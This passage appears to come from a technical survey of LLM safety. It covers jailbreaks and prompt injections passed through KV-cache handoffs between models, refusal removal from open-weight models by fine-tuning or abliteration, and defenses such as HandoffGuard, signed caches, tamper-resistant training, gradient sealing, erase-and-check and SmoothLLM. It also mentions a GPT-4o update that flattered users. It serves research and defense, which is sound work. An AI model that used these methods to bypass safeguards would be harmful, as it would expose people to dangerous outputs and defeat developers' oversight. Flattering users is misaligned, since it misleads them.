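Refusing prefixes alone would not have protected DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A jailbreak that people had already shared on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on 100% of requests, using only the user's message. Struppek and colleagues estimate that it took an attacker about 15 minutes to use this jailbreak, compared with 150 minutes to develop the prefix.

The check also covers only the newest reply. Programs usually send a hosted model the whole conversation with each request, and a client could invent earlier replies in which the model agreed to help. To prevent that, the server would have to keep its own copy of the conversation or verify the client's copy, as Anthropic does for Claude's reasoning.

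### Passing a cache instead of text

The model reads an answer prefix as tokens, but in a newer arrangement, the model that answers never reads most of its input.

Developers increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which usually exchange written messages. Each agent has to process the text it receives, even if another model has just processed the same text. This first stage, which produces the KV cache, can take a lot of computation for a long document. An agent could let the next one skip this work by sending its cache instead of the text.

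Two models can share a cache directly only if they are copies of the same model. Different models may have different numbers of layers, and even where the sizes match, the same numbers represent different things in each. Researchers have therefore built mappers, which convert one model's cache into a form another can use. The model that reads the text is the source, and the one that answers is the target.

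One mapper, developed at NVIDIA, uses linear formulas. To fit one, developers run both models on the same sample texts. Let $a_p$ be the source's cache entries for token $p$ and $b_p$ the target's own entries. Ridge regression then finds the matrix $W$ that minimizes

$$\sum_p \lVert b_p - W a_p \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2,$$

where the second term keeps the numbers in $W$ from growing too large. Nothing in this formula measures whether the target still refuses harmful requests. A small error in the cache could matter little for ordinary questions and a lot for refusals.

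*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports NVIDIA's finding that its mapper kept 73% to 98% of the target's accuracy and made the reading stage 2.7 to 25 times faster. Baser and colleagues studied the effect on safety by testing four types of mapper on model pairs from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Ministral 3 families. They fitted each mapper once to educational web pages and once to chat conversations, which gave 24 combinations. The target processed only the last token before its reply, and everything earlier came from the source through the mapper.

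### An injection defense that never reads the injection

Suppose a coding assistant sends a cheap subagent to read a web page. The main agent has been specially trained to ignore instructions in web pages. If the subagent returns its cache, the main agent starts writing without having processed the page.

Baser and colleagues tested this with Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta's researchers trained to resist prompt injection. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B acted as the subagent. In the first test, AlpacaFarm, Baser's team added a harmless instruction to 208 documents, telling the model to print a certain word. They used eight kinds of wording and placement. In the second test, TaskTracker, they planted other tasks, such as coding requests and harmful questions. The table shows how often the answering model followed the planted instruction.

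| Model that reads the content | Model that answers | AlpacaFarm | TaskTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mappers fitted to web pages | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 26.2–29.7% | 6.7–12.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mappers fitted to chats | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 1.9–44.2% | 10.6–20.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no mapper | Meta-SecAlign-8B | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 24.8% |

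The fourth row explains most of the result. Meta-SecAlign-8B is close enough to the original Llama 3.1 8B to use its cache without conversion, so there was no mapper to introduce errors. It still followed almost as many AlpacaFarm instructions as the undefended model. The training had mainly changed how the model represents untrusted text while reading it. That protection disappears when another model reads the text, and a more accurate mapper probably wouldn't restore it.

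The lowest figure, 1.9%, isn't a sign of resistance. With that mapper, the target often refused the whole request, including the user's legitimate task.

The attacker in this test only needs to plant text in a web page and can do so without access to any cache. This is enough because the operator's own system delivers the text to the main agent in a form the agent's training did not cover.

### Jailbreaks through a handoff

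The same thing can happen to refusals. Baser and colleagues sent harmful requests from HarmBench through the 24 combinations and compared each result with the result when the target read the request itself. The table shows how many combinations had a statistically significant rise in success rate. For templates, it shows how many had a significant rise with at least one of ten templates.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Combinations with a significant rise | Largest rise, in percentage points |
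|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Text | 13 of 24 | 24.6 |
| Published jailbreak template | Text | 21 of 24 | 69.2 |
| Switching back and forth between models | Text, and a way to trigger the switch | 16 of 24 | 38.8 |
| Replaced source model | Control of the source | 24 of 24 | 45.4 |
| GCG suffix optimized through the mapper | Weights of both models and the mapper | 11 of 24 | 55.0 |

The first row covers a conversion between two models that both have refusal training, with no attack on the system. In seven of the 13 cases, the target complied significantly more often than the source would have on its own, so it had not simply inherited the source's weaker refusals. But on Llama, four of the eight mappers made the target refuse more often, though only two of those improvements remained when the researchers sampled replies at random.

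Replacing the source model is the most reliable attack. The researchers used publicly available copies of the source models that had been modified to remove their refusals. A developer might download such a copy by mistake, or another company might run the source. An attacker who controls the source has a reason to attack the target instead of asking the source directly, because the target is larger and more capable. One uncensored copy of Qwen3-14B answered 187 requests that Qwen3-32B refused. When Qwen3-32B received that copy's cache, it answered 123 of them.

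The last row compares two optimized attacks. Ordinary GCG, run directly on Llama 3.1 8B, succeeded on 37.5% of 40 requests. When the researchers optimized the suffix through the source model and one of the mappers, the rate was 92.5%. Attackers can therefore attack the mappers too, which have weaknesses that the target model doesn't.

The evidence suggests that the loss of refusals isn't just a symptom of a damaged cache, although mappers do make models less accurate in general. The mappers that lowered mathematics scores the most did not cause the largest increases in harmful answers, and an uncensored source raised the success rate by 16 to 48 points more than a normal source through the same mapper. The weakness also extends across model families. With one type of mapper that works between different families, a role-play template's success rate rose from 14.5% to 87.4%.

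In the model-switching test, the researchers converted the cache back and forth, but unlike in a real conversation, neither model wrote anything in between. Text that a model writes itself might restore some of its normal behavior, or it might add to the errors.

### Correcting the cache

Baser and colleagues first tried to repair the mapper by adding refusals to its sample texts. With an uncensored source, this lowered the success rate on one set of requests from 51.6% to about 32%, still well above the 20.5% for the target alone. A mapper fitted to refusals still has to translate the source's cache, which in effect already encodes compliance with the request.

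They also tested VReparo, an earlier method that adjusts the converted cache to look more like the target's own. With one Qwen mapper, it reduced the success rate of a role-play template from 54.7% to 27.7%, almost the normal level. But attacks from uncensored sources still succeeded at rates of up to 56.2% on Qwen and 58.8% on Llama.

Their own defense, HandoffGuard, adds a small learned correction to every converted entry before the target uses it. Training adjusts the guard $G$ so that the target replies as it would have done after reading the request $x$ itself. If $y$ is the target's normal reply and $\hat{C}$ the converted cache, the guard minimizes

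$$\sum_{t=1}^{32} \text{KL}\Big(P(\cdot \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \,\Big\|\, P(\cdot \mid G(\hat{C}), y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\Big).$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of next-token probabilities are the same and grows as they differ more. The sum covers only the first 32 tokens, which mostly determine whether the model refuses.

The standard guard was trained with caches from both a normal and an uncensored source model. A stricter guard was also trained with perturbed input embeddings in the source, as in latent adversarial training. The table gives success rates on HarmBench with an uncensored source. In the last column, the attacker also fine-tuned the source to defeat the stricter guard.

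| Source and target | Target alone | No guard | Standard guard | Strict guard | Strict guard, source fine-tuned against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3, 8B to 14B | 25.0% | 57.1% | 26.2% | 9.2% | 73.3% |
| Qwen3, 14B to 32B | 18.8% | 60.4% | 23.3% | 16.2% | 87.5% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 30.0% | 51.7% | 26.7% | 14.6% | 75.0% |

The standard guard brings the target close to its normal behavior and hardly affects its usefulness. It takes 3.6% to 8.2% of the time the target would need to read a long prompt itself. The strict guard is much less practical. On Llama, it made the target refuse 87.4% of harmless requests that used a role-play format. It also lowered the rate of successful prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-8B from 29.6% to zero, but mainly because the model refused 94% of the documents with planted instructions and 18% of the clean ones.

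The attack in the last column is harder to carry out than the others because it takes 300 steps of fine-tuning through the whole system and requires the guard's weights. When the researchers fine-tuned the source without the guard, the success rate against the strict guard was only 12.1% on Qwen and 9.2% on Llama. Keeping the guard secret therefore gives real protection, at least against sources like the ones the guard was trained on.

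The fine-tuned source succeeded in the same way as a prewritten answer prefix. The cache pushed the target to start with an agreeable phrase, and the target continued from there. Baser and colleagues measured an internal signal that normally distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones in the target. It stayed at the level for harmful requests, so the target had detected that the request was harmful but answered anyway. A server that refuses answer prefixes would not block this attack, because the attacker submits no prefix as text.

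### Filtering caches and marking them as authentic

A receiver might instead look for suspicious caches and discard them. Brito and Baquero (2026), in *When Latent Agents Lie*, tested this with several "specialist" agents, each holding part of the evidence for a question. Every specialist sent a coordinator its KV cache and a short written statement. All the agents ran the same model, Qwen3-4B, so they didn't need a mapper.

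On 7,405 questions from HotPotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents, the coordinator answered 45.0% exactly right when the specialists shared their caches, compared with 24.4% when they sent only text. But in a test of 65 questions, replacing part of one specialist's cache with random numbers reduced accuracy to nearly zero.

A verifier that read the written statements missed these attacks because the statements remained plausible. A second filter, which rejected caches with unusually large numbers, caught the crude attacks. Brito and Baquero then used gradients to find harmful caches whose numbers were of normal size. This attack reduced accuracy from 47% to 16% on 100 HotPotQA questions, and the filter rejected none of the altered caches. A trained detector did no better against an adaptive attack than discarding specialists at random. Honest caches are hard to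 tell from malicious ones partly because each specialist has different evidence, which can make an honest cache look unusual too.

The successful approach checked where the cache came from. The specialist's software computes a short code from the cache and a secret key shared with the coordinator. The code also covers the specialist's identity, the model, the session and the written statement. Anyone who alters the cache in transit would need the key to produce a matching code. In tests, the coordinator accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. After a rejection, it continued without that specialist, and accuracy on HotPotQA recovered to 45%.

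Standard cryptography should achieve these perfect scores, and they apply only to changes made after the specialist has sent its cache. A compromised specialist can sign a malicious cache with its own key. The marks also would not have stopped the prompt injections against Meta-SecAlign-8B, where an honest subagent read a malicious page and sent an authentic cache. They could help against a replaced source if the operator could verify which model was running, but Brito and Baquero leave that problem open.

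HandoffGuard and integrity marks therefore cover different failures, and an operator could use both. A more complete fix is to have the target read the original text itself, just as a server can retokenize its input. The target then runs under the conditions in which developers trained and tested it, but the operator loses the time that sharing the cache was meant to save. The extra time may be worthwhile for untrusted material such as web pages.

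### How widely such systems are deployed

Large services already move KV caches between machines. Often one server processes the prompt and another generates the answer. Both normally run the same model, so the second server receives the cache it would have computed itself. An intruder on the network could still tamper with the cache, and integrity marks are well suited to detecting this.

Transfer between different models is much newer. The mappers that Baser and colleagues tested come from research published in 2026, and they cite a company's November 4, 2026 post as an early example of a hosted service. Coding assistants already delegate work to subagents, but the subagents return their results as text, which the main agent has to read.

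## Open weights and fine-tuning access

A server operator can refuse an answer prefix or require the original text instead of a cache. Someone who downloads a model becomes its operator, so they can skip every check that runs outside the model and change the model itself. Customers of a fine-tuning service can also change a model, but the provider still holds the weights and runs the server.

### What the developer gives up

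A developer that hosts a model can filter its inputs and outputs, log what users do, ban accounts and update the safeguards when a new attack appears. The UK's AI Security Institute points out in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that releasing the weights permanently removes these options.

Hosting also lets a developer reverse a mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two of OpenAI's models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done that with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A repair to an open-weight model reaches only the users who choose to install it.

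Without logs, the developer may never learn that someone is misusing the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models. They conclude that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities before releasing weights than before launching a hosted service, because some of the risk from a hosted service can still be reduced after launch.

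### Removing refusals from the weights

Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests. This was already cheap in 2023. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 in computing. Yang and colleagues did something similar with only about a hundred examples.

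Another approach, called abliteration, edits the weights directly. Refusals depend heavily on one direction in a model's internal activations, and abliteration stops the weights from writing anything along that direction. It requires no training or specially chosen data, and according to *Fool's Gold* (2026) it takes minutes on consumer hardware.

A careless edit can damage the model. *Cleave* (2026) compared several methods on five open-weight models. One older method cut two of the models' accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems to 0.45%. The paper's own method preserved general abilities while raising the average attack success rate on GLM-320B by 55.8 percentage points across seven sets of harmful requests. The method's highest success rate was 68%, on OLMoE-7B. In longer conversations, GLM-320B's refusals fell from 9.4% of its turns to 1.6%.

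These results show that a careful edit can remove many refusals with little loss of ability, at least in the five models tested. They don't prove that this is possible for every open-weight model. Casper and colleagues claim more generally that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. If so, a defense can only increase the resources an attacker needs.

Larger models cost more to alter. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200. The model has 320 billion parameters, too many for most home computers to run. Tse and colleagues therefore expect well-resourced attackers to account for most of the risk from the largest models.

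Only one person has to pay to alter an open-weight model, because anyone can then download the altered copy. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, even when the data is harmless. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of a released model therefore provides little evidence about the safety of versions that other people make from it.

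### Fine-tuning services for closed models

Some providers let customers fine-tune a closed model without seeing its weights. The customer uploads training examples, the provider trains a copy, and the customer sends prompts to that copy. This gives an attacker a second interface besides chat, which safeguards that inspect chat messages don't automatically cover. Toh and Jain cite work by Zhan and colleagues, who used such a service to remove a closed model's refusal training.

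The provider can screen the training examples, but a customer can disguise harmful ones, and Casper and colleagues list reliably detecting them as an unsolved problem. Screening examples one at a time can also fail if a set of harmless examples can erode refusals, because every example may deserve to pass even though the resulting model is unsafe.

The provider has one great advantage over the developer of an open-weight model, because it holds the altered copy. It can measure the copy's refusals before letting the customer use it, keep its usual filters on the replies, delete the copy, and close the account. Toh and Jain emphasize that a provider can detect and revoke this kind of attack, whereas nobody can do so for downloaded weights. The comparison is fair, although a provider can't revoke an attack it fails to detect.

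A developer can offer fine-tuning as a trial before releasing a model's weights, to see what people would do with them. Casper and colleagues note that the developer would usually leave the training data unrestricted during such a trial, because restrictions would hide the misuse it wants to observe.

### GLM-5.2 and the limits of prompt tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers what was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai released it in June 2026. GLM-5.2 was similar in overall capabilities to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

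GLM-5.2's safeguards did well in some respects. CAISI sent the model 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused most of them both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI also used public attacks to try to hijack the model while it worked as an agent with email, calendars and documents, and none succeeded.

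Other results were worse. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI also gave it ten tasks, none openly malicious, that involved turning a known software flaw into a working attack. The model never refused, even in conversations of up to 300 messages.

CAISI states that these tests measure how easily someone can misuse the model "through prompting alone". They therefore give only a lower bound on how easily an open-weight model can be misused, because its users can still type prompts but can also edit the weights to remove its refusals.

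CAISI tested no copies with their refusals removed, so the assessment does not show how far above the bound the true figure lies. The difference could be large for openly malicious requests, because the released model refused most of them. It is probably small for the ten exploit tasks, because the model refused none of them.

The setup also affects the comparison with American models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without extra filters, as someone hosting the model would, and tested the American models through their providers' services with the usual filters on. This is a reasonable comparison of what users can get, but it doesn't show which company trained its model to refuse more reliably. GLM-5.2 might also behave differently on Z.ai's own service.

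### GLM-5.3 and Claude

Z.ai's next model was much better at cyberattacks. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and designed the tests, so someone else needs to repeat the comparison. The comparison also reflects the difference between hosted and open models. Claude's safeguards include classifiers on Anthropic's servers, while people who download GLM-5.3 have only the safeguards in the weights unless they add their own. For those people, the 64% is a lower bound, because they can alter the model if simple techniques fail.

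Vonk summarizes Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3's capabilities. In 410 attempts to build a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded 50 times. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected organizations because of its hacking ability, succeeded 56 times. That difference is small enough to be chance. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of other software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 failed them all.

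Z.ai's own figures show a larger gap between GLM-5.3 and the newer Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model gets in turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to a news report by Baptista and Chen. On a test of finding and confirming flaws, GLM-5.3 was slightly ahead, at 84.5% to 83.8%.

### Training against a simulated attacker

Developers would like to release weights whose safeguards survive fine-tuning. One approach, tamper-resistant training, includes the attack in the training process. An inner loop plays the attacker. It copies the current weights $\theta$ and fine-tunes the copy on harmful examples for $K$ steps:

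$$\theta_0 = \theta, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}(\theta_k).$$

An outer loop then measures how unsafe the attacked copy $\theta_K$ has become, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. It also has to preserve the model's ordinary abilities:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}}\big(\theta_K(\theta)\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(\theta).$$

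The developer discards the attacked copy and repeats the process with a new simulated attack. The aim is to find weights from which harmful fine-tuning makes little progress, which is harder than finding weights that make the model refuse harmful requests before any fine-tuning.

The outer loop is expensive because the attacked weights depend on the original ones. With a single inner step, the chain rule gives

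$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}}(\theta_1) = (I - \eta H)\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\text{unsafe}}(\theta_1),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $H$ holds the second derivatives of the attacker's loss. Each further step adds another factor of this kind. For a model with 8 billion parameters, $H$ would have $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries, so developers can't compute it in full. They can use approximations, such as ignoring $H$ altogether.

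More fundamentally, the training covers only the attacks that the inner loop simulates. A real attacker can train for longer than $K$ steps, use other data or alter the model in a different way. Casper and colleagues observe that each existing method trains against a narrow class of attacks. Pruning a model, merging it with another or storing its weights at lower precision can also weaken safeguards, and researchers have hardly tested tamper-resistant models against attackers who use these techniques deliberately.

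According to Casper and colleagues, the developers of these defenses initially often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. When other teams attacked the defenses, the best ones lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning, compared with dozens of steps for ordinary refusal training and unlearning.

Some of this gap comes from the units. A training step usually processes several examples, so 300 steps with 16 examples each would use 4,800 examples. But the outside tests showed that a defense can withstand one attack and fail against another, and that the attacker's training settings can affect the outcome. The defenses that lasted longest tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

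Even a safeguard that takes several thousand fine-tuning steps to remove might not deter anyone. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length could take minutes and cost tens of dollars. They leave open whether attackers would have more trouble getting suitable training data. If so, making an attack require more examples would be more valuable than making it require more computing time.

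### Gradient sealing

*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to slow the attacker by making the relevant gradients small before release, because fine-tuning changes weights in proportion to their gradients. The method does not differentiate through a simulated attack.

Let $S$ measure the model's forbidden capability, and suppose that the attacker takes one training step of size $\eta$ with gradient $g$. Under simplifying assumptions, the step can raise $S$ by at most

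$$\Delta S \le \eta L \,\lVert \Pi g \rVert + O(\eta^2),$$

where $\Pi g$ is the part of the gradient that lies along directions affecting $S$, and $L$ limits how fast $S$ can change. Ordinary unlearning lowers $S$ but does nothing in particular to $\Pi g$. Li and colleagues showed the consequence with a small model that had never seen certain invented authors from TOFU. They applied two unlearning methods in advance, which left the model's scores for facts about these authors at 0.112 and 0.032. Fine-tuning on such facts then raised the scores to 0.326 and 0.257.

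The method acts on gates inside the model's layers. A gate takes a number $u$ and outputs $\phi(u) = u/(1+e^{-u})$. The gradient for the gate's weights is proportional to the slope $\phi'(u)$, which is 0.5 at $u = 0$ and about $-0.0004$ at $u = -10$. Training therefore barely changes the weights of a gate whose input is far below zero.

To find the gates that matter, Li and colleagues fine-tune a disposable copy on a sample of forbidden material and note which gates' inputs rise. They then go back to the original weights and train the model to keep those inputs below a negative threshold $\tau$, by adding the penalty

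$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seal}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, u - \tau)^2\big]$$

to the usual terms for suppressing forbidden answers and preserving ordinary ones.

In the next table's experiment, the attacker taught models about invented authors who were new to the models. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how readily each model reproduced the answers after five of the attacker's ten passes through the data. The defender trained either on different facts about the same authors or on the same facts the attacker later used.

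| Model | No defense | Sealed using different facts | Sealed using the attacker's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.3 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 19.4 | 19.9 | 9.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 6.7 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 26.4 | 21.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 90.9 | 92.9 | 45.1 |

The third column shows the realistic case, because a developer can't know what data an attacker will choose. In that case, the protection was modest at best, and the largest Qwen model had none. Even when the defender had the attacker's exact data, the protection on that model did not last. Among the checkpoints that kept at least 90% of the model's ordinary performance, the attacker's best one scored 96.1.

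Sealing did better at stopping attackers from restoring hazardous knowledge that a model once had. The test used WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions, so guessing gives 25%. After 125 steps of fine-tuning, a version of Zephyr 7B with no defense answered 65.4% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 34.1% for the sealed version. On cybersecurity questions, the scores were 43.8% and 30.2%.

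However, an older unlearning method called RMU scored 34.8% on the same biology test, so sealing accounts for very little of the improvement. RMU's result also raises doubts about the strength of the attack, because ordinary unlearning usually fails within dozens of steps when outside teams test it. None of the attacks went beyond 150 steps, well short of the several hundred that defeated earlier tamper-resistant models.

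The "seal" was also partial. On one small model, it reduced the average slope of the chosen gates by about 23% on the attacker's data and 11% on ordinary data. Most of the gradient remained, which may explain why the attacker could still make progress.

### Making an altered model unreliable

*Fool's Gold* assumes that attackers will remove a model's refusals, and trains the model to become unreliable when they do. During training, the developer simulates the removal attack to produce an altered version of the weights, then trains this version to give wrong answers on hazardous subjects without any sign of which ones are wrong. Separate terms in the training objective preserve the released version's refusals and ordinary answers.

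An attacker who acted on a wrong answer about a weapon would waste time and materials, so the altered model might not be worth using. But a skilled attacker might check the answers against known facts, or retrain the altered model on correct ones. The trap also depends on the attacker altering the weights in roughly the way the developer simulated. An attacker who uses an answer prefix doesn't alter the weights and may never trigger the trap.

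Other researchers have tried to plant specific false beliefs about dangerous procedures in a model. Casper and colleagues report that these beliefs often fail to generalize and that the changes can spread to related facts. Such a defense therefore needs testing on harmless questions close to the hazardous subject, where a confident wrong answer would harm honest users.

### Malicious fine-tuning as a release test

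Even if developers can't rely on any defense to survive tampering, they can still find out what a model could do without its safeguards. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in two fields. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* calls this malicious fine-tuning.

For biology, OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, where players break into a specially prepared system to find hidden text. OpenAI intended the training to increase the model's abilities as well as remove its refusals, which makes this a more demanding test than abliteration.

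In OpenAI's tests, the maliciously trained gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger threshold in both fields. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

OpenAI's test doesn't assume that the attacker can use only one kind of input, because it measures what the model can do when someone can change the model itself. OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than most attackers, so its result is a useful estimate of the worst case. But a later attacker may have better training methods or connect the model to better tools, and the developer can't withdraw the weights by then.

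Comparing each new release with existing open-weight models can also let risk build up, because many small increases can add up to a large one. The fixed threshold in OpenAI's test guards against this, provided that the company doesn't raise it.

Few developers report similar tests. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had tested it with adversarial fine-tuning before release and published the results. Most technical reports on such models did not mention tampering tests. CAISI noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2 that Z.ai had not published results on any safeguards.

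The field also lacks a standard test of whether safeguards survive changes to a model's weights. Evaluators must choose the type of alteration, the data, the training settings and the length of the attack, and each choice can change the result. Two groups have published toolkits for running several attacks on a model, but Casper and colleagues find that none covers the full range. They warn that developers whose models are tested only with prompts have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in those tests but disappear under fine-tuning.

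### The case for open weights

Downloading a model has benefits that a hosted service can't fully match. A hospital or a government office can run it without sending confidential data to another company, and people can adapt it to languages that commercial developers neglect. AISI adds that users can build on a model that no provider can alter or withdraw. Tse and colleagues also argue that open weights spread control over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries.

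Safety research depends on open weights too. Schwinn and Geisler could run the protected models themselves, which let them show that circuit breakers were weaker than they had seemed. AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights. Fasano and colleagues, who criticize GLM-5.3's safeguards, acknowledge that the model's abilities can help people defend their systems.

Evidence of actual harm is also limited. In October 2026, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although its weights had been available for more than a month (Blanco, *GLM-5.3*, 2026). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It does count against predictions of an immediate wave of attacks, but a month is a short time, and misuse of an open-weight model is hard to trace because there are no logs.

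Toh and Jain accept most of the benefits but would tighten the conditions of access as capability rises. They propose open weights for educational models and would limit the most capable models to vetted organizations. Such a rule would preserve the developer's control where mistakes would do the most harm. It would also limit the study of those models to people approved by a regulator or a company.

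Developers can also delay a full release. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners evaluated the model. A delay gives a developer time to find problems while it can still act on them, and could give defenders a head start on fixing flaws, but it does not restrict the model after release.

Some technical schemes would let a developer keep partial control of a model for longer. The developer could release most of the model's layers and run the rest on its own servers, so every use would still pass through those servers. But attackers might be able to reconstruct the missing layers, and the constant communication would slow the model down. A developer could instead encrypt the weights so that the model accepts only inputs the developer has encrypted. Casper and colleagues report that current systems of this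 type can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, several thousand times fewer than GLM-5.3 has.

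## Formal guarantees and knowledge left out of training

A mathematical proof can cover inputs that nobody has tried, but only under certain conditions, and many published proofs assume a particular kind of input. Leaving knowledge out of training protects more reliably across different kinds of input, because a model can't reveal what it never learned. This protection can still fail if someone gives the model the missing knowledge.

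### Erase-and-check

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proved a guarantee for prompt filters. Suppose a filter recognizes a harmful request in plain words, but an attacker can fool it by adding a suffix. Their procedure, erase-and-check, removes tokens from the end of the prompt one at a time, up to a limit $d$, and runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

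If the suffix has at most $d$ tokens, one of the shortened versions is exactly the original request. For harmful requests $P$ and any suffix $s$, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{erase-and-check}(P+s)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\text{filter}(P)\big] \quad \text{whenever } |s| \le d,$$

where both functions give 1 for "harmful" and 0 for "safe". To cover suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the filter has to run 21 times.

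The filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful requests is also its guaranteed rate under attack, whichever tokens the attacker chose and however they found them. The developer therefore only has to measure the filter on ordinary requests. Llama 2, prompted to act as a filter, caught 92% of the requests in AdvBench, and a small classifier trained for the task caught all 120 of its test requests. The guarantee doesn't cover harmful requests that the filter misses even without an attack.

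The cost depends on where the attacker can add tokens. For a prompt of 40 tokens, of which up to 20 may be the attacker's, the filter has to check this many versions:

| Where the attacker can add tokens | Versions to check |
|---|---|
| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 611 |
| Scattered anywhere | about 619 billion |

In Kumar and colleagues' tests, checking for just six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt. More checks also mean more false alarms, because a harmless prompt has to pass all of them. The Llama 2 filter still passed 97% of harmless prompts when it checked for up to 20 tokens added at the end, but its accuracy fell faster when the attacker could insert a block of tokens anywhere.

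The proof assumes that an attack adds a list of tokens to the tokens of the request. An attacker who types a suffix adds characters instead, and the tokenizer may merge the end of the request with the start of the suffix. In that case, no shortened version of the prompt exactly matches the original request. The filter would probably still recognize a request with a damaged last word, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

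### Why the guarantee doesn't extend to embeddings and pictures

The theorem as written doesn't apply to added embeddings, because $s$ is a list of tokens and the filter reads text. The argument does extend to one case, where an attacker appends up to 20 embeddings to an unmodified request. Removing positions from the end still recovers the request, whatever the embeddings were.

But an attacker who can send embeddings can alter the request itself instead of adding to it. The attack described earlier that shifts a request's own embeddings does this, so there is nothing to erase.

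Dropping the picture from a prompt exposes harmful content to the filter if that content is in the text. If it is in the picture, as in the attack described earlier that pairs a picture of a forbidden subject with a vague question, the filter checks only the harmless question.

### SmoothLLM

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) observed in *SmoothLLM* that the suffixes found by GCG usually stop working when a few characters change. Their defense therefore makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each, and sends every copy to the model. It then returns one of the replies that agree with the majority on whether to comply.

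The guarantee assumes that the suffix is "$k$-unstable", which means that the attack fails exactly when at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. Let $p$ be the probability that the attack fails on one altered copy. This follows from $k$, the lengths of the prompt and suffix, and the percentage of characters changed. The probability that the whole defense succeeds is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t} p^t (1-p)^{N-t}.$$

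With ten copies, the success probability is 99.4% when $p = 0.8$ but only 15% when $p = 0.3$. Voting helps the defender when most altered copies are safe and hurts when most are not.

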